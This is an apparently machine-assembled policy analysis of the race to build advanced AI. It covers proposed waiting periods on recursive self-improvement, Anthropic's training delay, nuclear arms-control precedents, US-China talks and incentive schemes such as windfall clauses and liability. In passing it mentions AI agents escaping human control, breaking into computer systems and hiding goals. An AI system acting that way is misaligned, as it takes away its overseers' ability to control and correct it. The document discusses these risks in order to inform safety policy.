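As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, OpenAI's proposal differs from Amodei's mainly in who decides. OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law. OpenAI did not specify the first limit, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A proposal this vague does little to change what developers expect their rivals to do.

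### How a waiting period would work

Amodei's most specific proposal would delay recursive self-improvement. A frontier model with significantly greater abilities would be barred from helping to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Researchers would use that time to study the model.

Suppose that a developer would need 200 days to build its next model with the help of its old one. A new model could speed up this work, but only after the wait, and the researchers would keep using the old model until then. The table shows how long the whole job would take:

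| Wait | New model doubles the speed of research | New model makes research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 20 days |
| 14 days | 107 days | 33 days |
| 75 days | 138 days | 88 days |

With a 75-day wait, the old model would help complete 37.5% of the work before the new one could begin. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the wait would lengthen the job by about 38%. If it made research ten times as fast, the job would take more than four times as long as without the wait. The rule would therefore slow development more as AI sped up research. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

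The rule's effect depends on which models count as significantly more capable, because a company could make many small improvements that each fell below the threshold. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) generously assumes that the rule would cover every small improvement from January 2027. Even then, his median estimates are that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain.

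Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and exempted work on safety. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. No other developer has to wait, so only Anthropic would fall behind. It also has to decide which research improves safety and which improves capabilities, though a better method for controlling a model may well improve both.

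The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he calculates that if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, the rule would delay the escape by at most 84 days. The delay in the table above is shorter because work with the old model continues during the wait. Häggström thinks Anthropic should at least adopt the longer wait on its own. Amodei's proposal would instead impose it on every frontier company at once, so that none would gain by refusing.

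### What Anthropic's training delay cost

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January.

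UA.News reports that dozens of engineers at one AI developer moved from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. The company also said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues. It postponed full internal use of one model and stopped general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay could use up half the lead. But in Lifland's model, the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The main reason for the difference is that research continues while the training run is delayed. Amodei acknowledged that smaller experiments would recover some of the lost time.

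Outsiders cannot check either the original date or the new one. The best evidence that the date changed is Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, which mentioned a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches notes that a false statement there could have legal consequences. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, so it treated caution as a commercial risk.

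Anthropic's share price shows little about what investors thought of the delay. AI stocks had fallen after the September calls for a slowdown, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the November announcement. However, a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and its rivals copy the practice to attract staff, customers and good publicity. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice.

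This works only if there are several developers, because a monopolist's employees would have nowhere else to go. It may explain why OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators almost immediately, but OpenAI had just had a serious incident of its own and might have wanted outside help anyway. Amodei's account of recruitment comes from his own experience, and outsiders cannot tell how often recruitment changed another company's decisions.

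The argument is strongest for practices that people can see. A job applicant can easily find out whether a company publishes risk reports, but not whether it spent long enough looking for hidden goals in its latest AI system. Pressure from customers, as in Tsoy's model, also works best on practices they can see.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a leading company and that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi objects that Anthropic's rivals therefore copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He believes that even the best current practices are far from adequate for superintelligence. If so, the added speed may do more harm than the copied practices do good. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. The Mythos delay is some evidence for this, but it doesn't show whether the industry would be safer if Anthropic had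 never joined the race.

Anthropic's lobbying is another test of its intentions, and whether it spends money and influence on a strong bill will be better evidence than another essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams (2026), that bill would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm were imminent. Amodei now says that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

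### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules come to benefit the companies they are supposed to control. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while start-ups and companies with many small, customised models cannot.

Compliance that cost $20 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $40 billion in revenue, but 40% for a company with $50 million. Rules with high fixed compliance costs could therefore reduce the number of competitors. In most race models, this would make the remaining developers more careful, but it would also concentrate power, which Davidson and colleagues warn could make a coup easier.

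The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which applies only to frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. A start-up that adapts a small model would not have to wait. Legislators could protect competition by exempting small companies from the other rules too, but that would not address the danger some safety advocates worry about, which is that anyone can download small models and strip them of their safeguards.

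Other critics distrust the companies for nearly the opposite reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices he wants to make compulsory. Karpf would rather have public authorities enforce the law without letting the industry design the rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fear that official tests could lead to dangerous models being approved, because nobody knows how to establish that a model is safe.

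Sacks expects the rules to be too burdensome for small companies, while Bullock and Karpf expect them to be too lenient on large ones. A law could fail in both ways if it required expensive paperwork from everyone but never stopped a frontier company from training its next model. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI start-up, adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could stop AI systems.

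### Stopping instead of pacing

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Sanders compares slowing AI development to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff.

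Under a limit on the pace of AI development, developers still want to be first at every stage, so each has a reason to test the limit. A ban on building superintelligence would remove that incentive, because no company could lawfully gain from building it first. The government would still have to decide which systems were too capable and detect secret work on them.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will have great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But Anthropic would make that judgment itself, and it would have a strong commercial reason to remain optimistic.

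Häggström goes further than the bill and says that a company that may destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. The race models give only limited support to the idea that stopping would reduce risk. In Gan's main calculation, going from four developers to three lowers the probability of catastrophe only slightly, and the benefit could disappear if the company that left was the most careful. But a company's departure might persuade governments that the danger is real, which Gan's model does not include.

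An American ban would affect all the leading American companies at once but not their Chinese competitors. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, American developers would resume research at the slowest speed that kept them ahead.

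A plan to slow US AI development depends on how quickly China would catch up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to copy or steal. If China were nine months behind and its developers worked at half their present speed without new American models, they would need eighteen months to reach the current American level. The United States would still have to decide what to do if China kept going.

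## How states have handled dangerous technology races

The United States faced a similar decision in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and knew that the Soviet Union could eventually build them too. It could try to keep its lead for as long as possible, or trade it for an agreement that bound everyone. Such cases show what leaders and followers demanded of each other, though nobody can rerun them with a different number of competitors to see what would change.

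### The Baruch Plan

Some scientists and officials worried about a nuclear arms race before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. That September, the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the path from these warnings to an official American offer to give up the bomb.

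The offer grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts drafted for the State Department. They thought inspections alone could not stop states from making bombs, so they proposed a United Nations agency that would own all the raw material for bombs and do all the dangerous work. States could still run power stations. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would have a great advantage if the agreement collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the report relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, not on immediate punishment.

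Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States in the negotiations, made the plan tougher and presented it on 14 June 1946 in a speech that began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under his version, no state could veto the punishment of violators, and punishment could include an atomic attack. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at a later stage.

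Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with nearly the reverse. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking force. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The order of the steps mattered a great deal, because either side might end up worse off if the agreement collapsed halfway:

| Plan | Early step | American position after a collapse | Soviet position after a collapse |
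|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch | Survey of Soviet resources | Still has its bombs and knows more about its rival | Has no bombs and has revealed secret information |
| Gromyko | Destruction of all bombs | Has no bombs but knows how to make them | Has no bombs but may have a secret programme |

Zaidi and Dafoe call Baruch's order of steps a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have stopped partway through while losing little. Gromyko's order was as unacceptable to the Americans as Baruch's was to the Soviets. Baruch concentrated on the formal veto, but it probably mattered much less than the order of steps, because war would have been the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement, whatever the voting rules were.

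The United States had a reason to offer to trade its monopoly for a permanent ban, since the monopoly might last only four years. But while it lasted, the United States could insist on keeping its bombs until the Soviet Union had complied. The Soviet Union could expect a stronger position once it had a bomb of its own. It tested one in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Those who had expected a longer monopoly would have seen less need to compromise.

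In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The ten votes were of little use without the Soviet Union, the only rival close to building a bomb. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. By 1959, it and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000. Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by the end of 1964.

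The collapse of the talks does not prove that a fairer offer would also have failed. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the collapse, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single case. Still, having only two main competitors was not enough to make agreement easy. When one side is ahead, almost any order of steps exposes one side to more risk than the other.

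### An agreement between two powers

The forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes what followed the plan's failure in 1946 as a series of "partial measures". The most important agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers and strictly limited their missile defences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study published as the United States prepared for a second round of talks, presented the 1946 failure as a source of lessons for the negotiators.

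Two conditions had changed since 1946. Both countries now had enough weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack, so each could accept a freeze and still deter the other. They could also count each other's launchers by satellite without letting inspectors onto their territory, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

SALT verification did not have to be perfect, because a dozen hidden missiles would have made little difference when each side had more than a thousand. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons add much less to a state's security once it can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. If AI systems can speed up their own development, a small hidden lead might become decisive. An agreement on AGI may therefore need better verification than SALT had, even with only two parties.

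The 1972 agreements were also narrow. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries added more. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, credits SALT with preparing the way for later treaties that reduced arsenals further. The treaty on missile defences lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences that the treaty prohibited.

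### An agreement among nearly all states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, has about 190 members. It allows the five that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their weapons. The others promise not to acquire any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear facilities. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

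The treaty may be consistent with the market experiments, in which four sellers never managed to limit their output together, because most of its members were not close competitors. Many had no realistic way to build a bomb, and others relied on a superpower's protection. Inspectors could identify which country broke the rules, whereas a seller in the experiments could punish a rival only by hurting all the others too. The United States and the Soviet Union also both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small, and had the power to pressure other countries.

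The difficulty of an agreement therefore depends less on how many states sign it than on how many could gain from breaking it and whether the strongest states want the same result. A similar treaty on AGI could work with many members if only two or three could build AGI. But the others would have to accept permanent inferiority in a technology with much greater commercial value than nuclear weapons. Countries can get electricity from a reactor without having a bomb, but the most profitable AI systems may also be the most dangerous.

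### Space, nuclear weapons and AGI

Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting, compare a possible AGI race with the space race and the nuclear arms race. They expect AGI to be the hardest to manage:

| | Space race | Nuclear race | AGI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incentives** | National pride and military advantage | Military power, but few states want to use the weapons | Large profits and perhaps a decisive advantage |
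| **Who can compete** | Governments at first, because of the cost | Governments, because of the cost | Companies, and perhaps small groups |
| **Monitoring** | Satellites can see launch sites | Satellites can see large sites, and weapons need distinctive materials | Dangerous work can look like civilian work |

The second row has held up only in part. Duettmann and colleagues expected falling costs to let many more developers build AI, and cheap, capable models are now common. But only a handful of companies can build the most capable ones, and they need large data centres to do it. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms may eventually allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, the number of possible competitors will grow, which is a reason to seek an agreement while there are still few.

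The space race also gave way to cooperation that may be hard to repeat with AGI. The International Space Station attracted partners because joint projects could often outspend countries that stayed out. Duettmann and colleagues think a coalition to build AGI would have less appeal if a small developer could succeed alone. They also warn that as one state gets closer to AGI, its rivals have more reason to stop it. The leading state could promise that its system was safe and would benefit everyone, but it would find this very hard to prove.

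### Export controls

America's main measure against Chinese competition in AI is to restrict exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. When the Commerce Department introduced broad controls in October 2022, it said they were meant to keep China from using advanced chips for military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Since then, American politicians have increasingly defended the controls as a way to stay ahead in AI.

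Rendall and colleagues note that the United States repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But in November 2026, it tightened them days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An economist quoted in the article says Chinese officials attribute the new restrictions to divisions within the American government.

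Trump said after the meeting that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, but added that China would make its own if American companies did not sell to it. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish.

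In the full-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. Export controls could therefore make a race safer by widening the lead, or more dangerous by raising enmity. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. Suppose export controls widen the lead to 0.3. Safety rises to 0.6 if enmity stays the same, but falls to 0.33 if enmity rises to 0.9. In this example, the controls make the race more dangerous if they push enmity above 0.75.

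Real governments do not follow this formula, but the example implies that supporters of export controls need to show both that the controls slow China more than they encourage it to make its own chips, and that American developers will use the extra time for safety.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Their accounts agree on these points but differ in emphasis.

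The White House said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and that the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, he added that the countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

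The Chinese government described the US-China talks held before the summit as candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, its foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel but did not adopt Trump's term. It said only that China "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A ministry spokesman called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

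It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still to come. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but that was a conversation between leaders rather than a working session of officials. According to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026), the Chinese account of their meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI and mentioned keeping it under human control. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

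Weaker agreements have attracted more countries. At Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for cooperation on the risks of advanced AI. Both the United States and China signed, but the declaration did not require anyone to slow down or accept inspections.

### What an incident channel could do

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say in its announcement when the US-China channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two countries would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution,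 also interviewed by VOA, expects the channel to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo adds that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. A simple example shows why. Suppose that 80% of serious incidents are accidents and 20% are deliberate attacks. An honest government sends an alert after an accident if it knows about it, while an attacker sends a false alert half the time to hide its responsibility. The table shows how likely it is that an incident was an accident:

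| Share of accidents that lead to an alert | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 44% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |

If companies report most accidents, an alert is reassuring, but an accident that a company conceals could look like an attack. If they report only half, alerts don't help distinguish accidents from attacks, because attackers also send alerts half the time.

A good channel could prevent a war over a misunderstanding, but each country would still have as much to gain from reaching AGI first. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can manage. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This is much like 1946, except that both countries now have the technology and neither knows how long the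 lead will last.

### The case for a national race

Supporters of a race argue that the leading country can use its lead to make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States stop for a few months to work on alignment without China passing it. He thought it could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

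The other main argument is about who would control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner fears that it could keep a totalitarian government in power permanently, and Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In 2024, an advisory commission recommended that Congress set up an AGI development programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

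The race models give the first argument some support, because a leader that is far ahead has more room to take precautions, but it must also want to take them. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced a policy of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about alignment. They also doubt that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm China without unacceptable harm.

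The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent for negotiating from strength. In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had already used them, but it could not get the Soviet Union to accept the plan. A superintelligence might provide much more leverage than a few atomic bombs, but it would also give the weaker side more reason to act before the leader finished building it.

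### The case against

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. A state that races must believe superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if its rival believes this too, the rival has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds, so the danger of war grows with the expected advantage. Katzke and Futerman add that hurrying makes loss of control more likely, and that a small group that controlled superintelligence could undermine democracy at home.

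"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that states face a "trust dilemma", the coordination game described earlier, because each would rather that nobody built superintelligence than win a dangerous race. This conclusion depends on both governments taking the dangers seriously. A government that thinks it can win safely and quickly may still prefer to race whatever its rival does.

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in an AI race between the United States and China. One country could lose to the other, the race could lead to war, or both could lose control of AI. They think a race would encourage states to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, because leaders would have less time to respond in a crisis. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, which partly automated the decision to launch. Tension over Taiwan and its chip factories could add to the danger.

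However, they are less certain than Katzke and Futerman about preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is very close, and a nuclear state would hesitate to attack another over research that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government that saw its rival's AI improving itself rapidly might take a similar risk.

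Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome every measure states might take to protect their nuclear weapons. If he is right, a rival has less reason to start a preventive war, and the leader has less to gain from racing. Espionage could have a similar effect, since a lead is worth little if rivals can steal the technology. The case for racing is therefore strongest if the winner's advantage would be large and lasting, and its rival either does not realise this or cannot do anything about it.

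### Whether China is racing

An American slowdown would be much less risky if China were not trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to do so. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that almost all claims about a Chinese race to superintelligence come from people and organisations associated with the United States. Some of these organisations are technology companies, which have a commercial interest in less regulation. Neither country has been as secretive as states were during the nuclear arms race.

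This is only partly reassuring, because a government could hide a project, and Chinese companies might reach superintelligence through ordinary commercial competition without a national plan. But if China is not racing, an American crash programme could persuade it to start. Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" gives China a reason to fear coming second, even if it had not seen AI as a race before.

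Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with China. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent this. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing this information did not require either country to give up weapons or trust the other's promises.

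AI safety research may be harder to share because some of it also makes systems more useful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, making a dangerous system slightly safer could also encourage a state to deploy it sooner. The best methods to share are therefore those that help a developer detect or stop a dangerous system without making it more capable. Rivals could exchange these even if they could not agree on who should lead or how fast to go.

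## Ways to change what racing pays

Sharing safety methods can make AGI safer, but it does not change the reward for being first. A developer in Gan's model has two reasons to hurry. Arriving early improves its odds of winning the commercial prize, and most of the danger that its speed creates falls on its rivals. Gan removed these reasons one at a time in a race between three developers. The table shows the probability of catastrophe under two assumptions about how dangerous the race is:

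| Case | Very dangerous race | Less dangerous race |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 75% | 25% |
| Arriving early no longer helps to win the prize | 12% | About 10% |
| Each developer counts all the danger its own research adds | 33% | About 8% |
| Both changes | 6% | 4% |

Either change helps a great deal. Removing the advantage of speed works better in the very dangerous race, while making developers account for the danger works slightly better in the other race.

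Safety rules reduce the risk less if they leave both reasons to race in place. If all three developers spent 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk in the very dangerous race would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord will not slow the race. If only one developer slowed to the pace that is best for the three together, the risk would fall to 57%, compared with 6% if all three did.

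### Sharing the gains

A windfall clause is a promise by developers to give away a large share of any extremely large profits they make from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the *Racing to the Precipice* model and found that it could also make a race safer.

Their version adds the share of the prize that the winner gives away, *t*, and "donation enmity", *d*, which measures how much a firm dislikes the causes that get the money. At *d* = 0, a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at *d* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. Losers value the donated part as much as the winner does, so firms race only for the part that the winner keeps. The clause multiplies enmity between firms by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*).

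Suppose that every firm knows the others' capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.2. The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity:

| Share pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
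| All | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by promising to give away 65% of the prize, because it no longer has to risk a disaster to stay ahead. A larger pledge would reduce its payoff without making the race any safer.

To persuade firms to sign, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. A firm then risks nothing by signing first. They also calculated when firms would agree to give away the whole prize before anyone knew who was ahead. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability (μ) of 2, their formulas give these results:

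| Firms in the race | Risk of disaster without the clause | Highest donation enmity at which firms sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.81 |

In this model, there is no risk of disaster if every firm signs the pledge, so firms gain more from signing when there are more competitors and the race is more dangerous. Five firms would sign even if they would rather a rival kept the prize than have it go to the chosen causes. But a single refusal stops the clause from taking effect, and a refusal is more likely among ten firms than among two.

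A firm that turns out to be far ahead may regret signing. If its lead is at least as large as enmity, it can take every precaution and still win, so the clause only costs it money. This happens in 56% of the two-firm races above and 24% of the five-firm races. Bova and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in concluding that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned their positions. A court would have to hold the leader to its promise, and O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a firm with enough AI-driven wealth might be able to disrupt legal proceedings.

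The winner could share the prize with its rival instead of giving it to charity. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan calculated how large the loser's share must be to keep both players from deploying too early. In the earlier example, where deploying costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each player 100, the loser needs about 45% of AGI's value after one year of safety research. If a catastrophe costs each player 1,000, the loser needs 49.5%, almost an equal split.

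Companies could write such a split into a contract. States would find this harder, because a government that fears domination by its rival may not accept money as compensation, and no court could make the winner pay.

### Making developers liable

Liability could slow a race by making a developer pay for harm it causes to others. In Tan's model, a shared loss does not deter a player from deploying first, but a penalty that falls only on the player that deployed an unsafe AGI does.

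Suppose again that AGI is worth 60, deploying it costs 10, and each year of safety research halves the chance that it is unsafe. The table shows when deploying first becomes better than letting the rival do so:

| Liability for an unsafe AGI | Chance of safety at which a player deploys | Safety research before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 3 months |
| 40 | 50% | 1 year |
| 100 | 69% | 1.7 years |
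| 200 | 81% | 2.4 years |

If each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, the best liability is 200, because the deploying player then takes both players' losses into account. The best liability is higher if there are more players or if losses to the public also count. Smaller penalties still help. For example, a penalty of 40 extends the wait from three months to a year.

The main limit of liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose that hurrying raises the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. This adds $200 billion in expected harm, but a company with $1 trillion in assets would expect to lose only $10 billion, so it would hurry if that earned it $11 billion. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change its decision. The worst catastrophes might also leave no court to make it pay.

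For this reason, Tan proposes that developers deposit collateral with an independent custodian before they deploy an AGI. The custodian would return the money once the system had proved safe. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the money even if no harm followed. This removes the need to collect money after a disaster, but the deterrent is still no larger than what the developer can raise. It also works only if inspectors can tell a safe AGI from an unsafe one. If they cannot, a developer could get its certificate and then face no penalty for the remaining danger.

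Tan acknowledges that a developer might willingly lose the collateral if winning brought it total dominance. Liability therefore works best where AGI is valuable but wouldn't give the winner that kind of dominance. It can apply to any number of companies under one government, although small companies may be unable to provide the collateral. It does little to deter a government's own project, because the government would be collecting from itself.

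### A matchmaker that charges a fee

With a voluntary scheme, a government might not need to impose the charge. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an independent organisation that would help developers work together, charge them for the danger their collaboration created and spend the money on alignment research. The fee would work like the Pigouvian tax described earlier.

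Suppose two developers could raise their combined value by 20 if they shared data, computing power and some research findings. Working out what to share, negotiating a contract and checking that both kept to it would cost them 25, so they don't share. The matchmaker specialises in this work and can do it at almost no cost.

But sharing also brings AGI closer. If it cuts the time for safety research from 12 months to nine, the chance of safety in the example above falls from 50% to 41%. The fee equals the extra expected harm, which is about 9 if a catastrophe causes a loss of 100. The developers divide the remaining gain of 11, so both are better off than if they had worked alone.

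Developers who have used the matchmaker once might be tempted to deal directly the next time and save the fee. The matchmaker would exclude any developer caught doing so from future deals. Kapelko compares this to the diamond trade, where dealers enforce agreements without courts, and expects the threat of exclusion to work best in a small group whose members need one another repeatedly.

The fee can be too high for developers to accept. If a catastrophe in the example cost 1,000 instead of 100, the fee would be about 95, far more than the developers could gain by cooperating. They would refuse the deal, and the matchmaker would have no money for safety research. Kapelko assumes that the gains from cooperation will be much larger than any reasonable fee, but this becomes less likely as the danger grows. The fee also applies only to joint work, so a developer that races alone pays nothing.

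The scheme's effect on the race therefore depends on the research it pays for. Kapelko uses Tan's model to show that faster safety research can eventually close the suicide region, the range of AGI values where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If the loser gets nothing, the region never closes completely. With a cost of 10 and a shared loss of 100, the region closes when the chance of safety reaches 98.75% if the loser gets a tenth of AGI's value, and 92.5% if the loser gets three tenths. The fund would work better alongside a promise to share AGI's value with the loser.

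More deals bring in more money, but doubling their number makes the region close only about 30% sooner. If too much of the funded research also improves capabilities, the scheme makes the race worse, and extra deals cannot fix that. Kapelko proposes that the matchmaker measure this overlap for every grant and publish the results. Nobody has tried the scheme, and its success depends on telling safety research from capabilities research. Some of the deals might also raise antitrust problems.

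### Merging the competitors

If developers or countries owned shares in one project, they would gain little by beating one another. Gan's formulas imply that a single developer would choose the pace that three would have chosen jointly, which would reduce the risk in the very dangerous race from 75% to 6%. If one capable rival stayed out, the resulting two-way race would still have a risk of 53%, so most of the reduction comes from including the last serious competitor.

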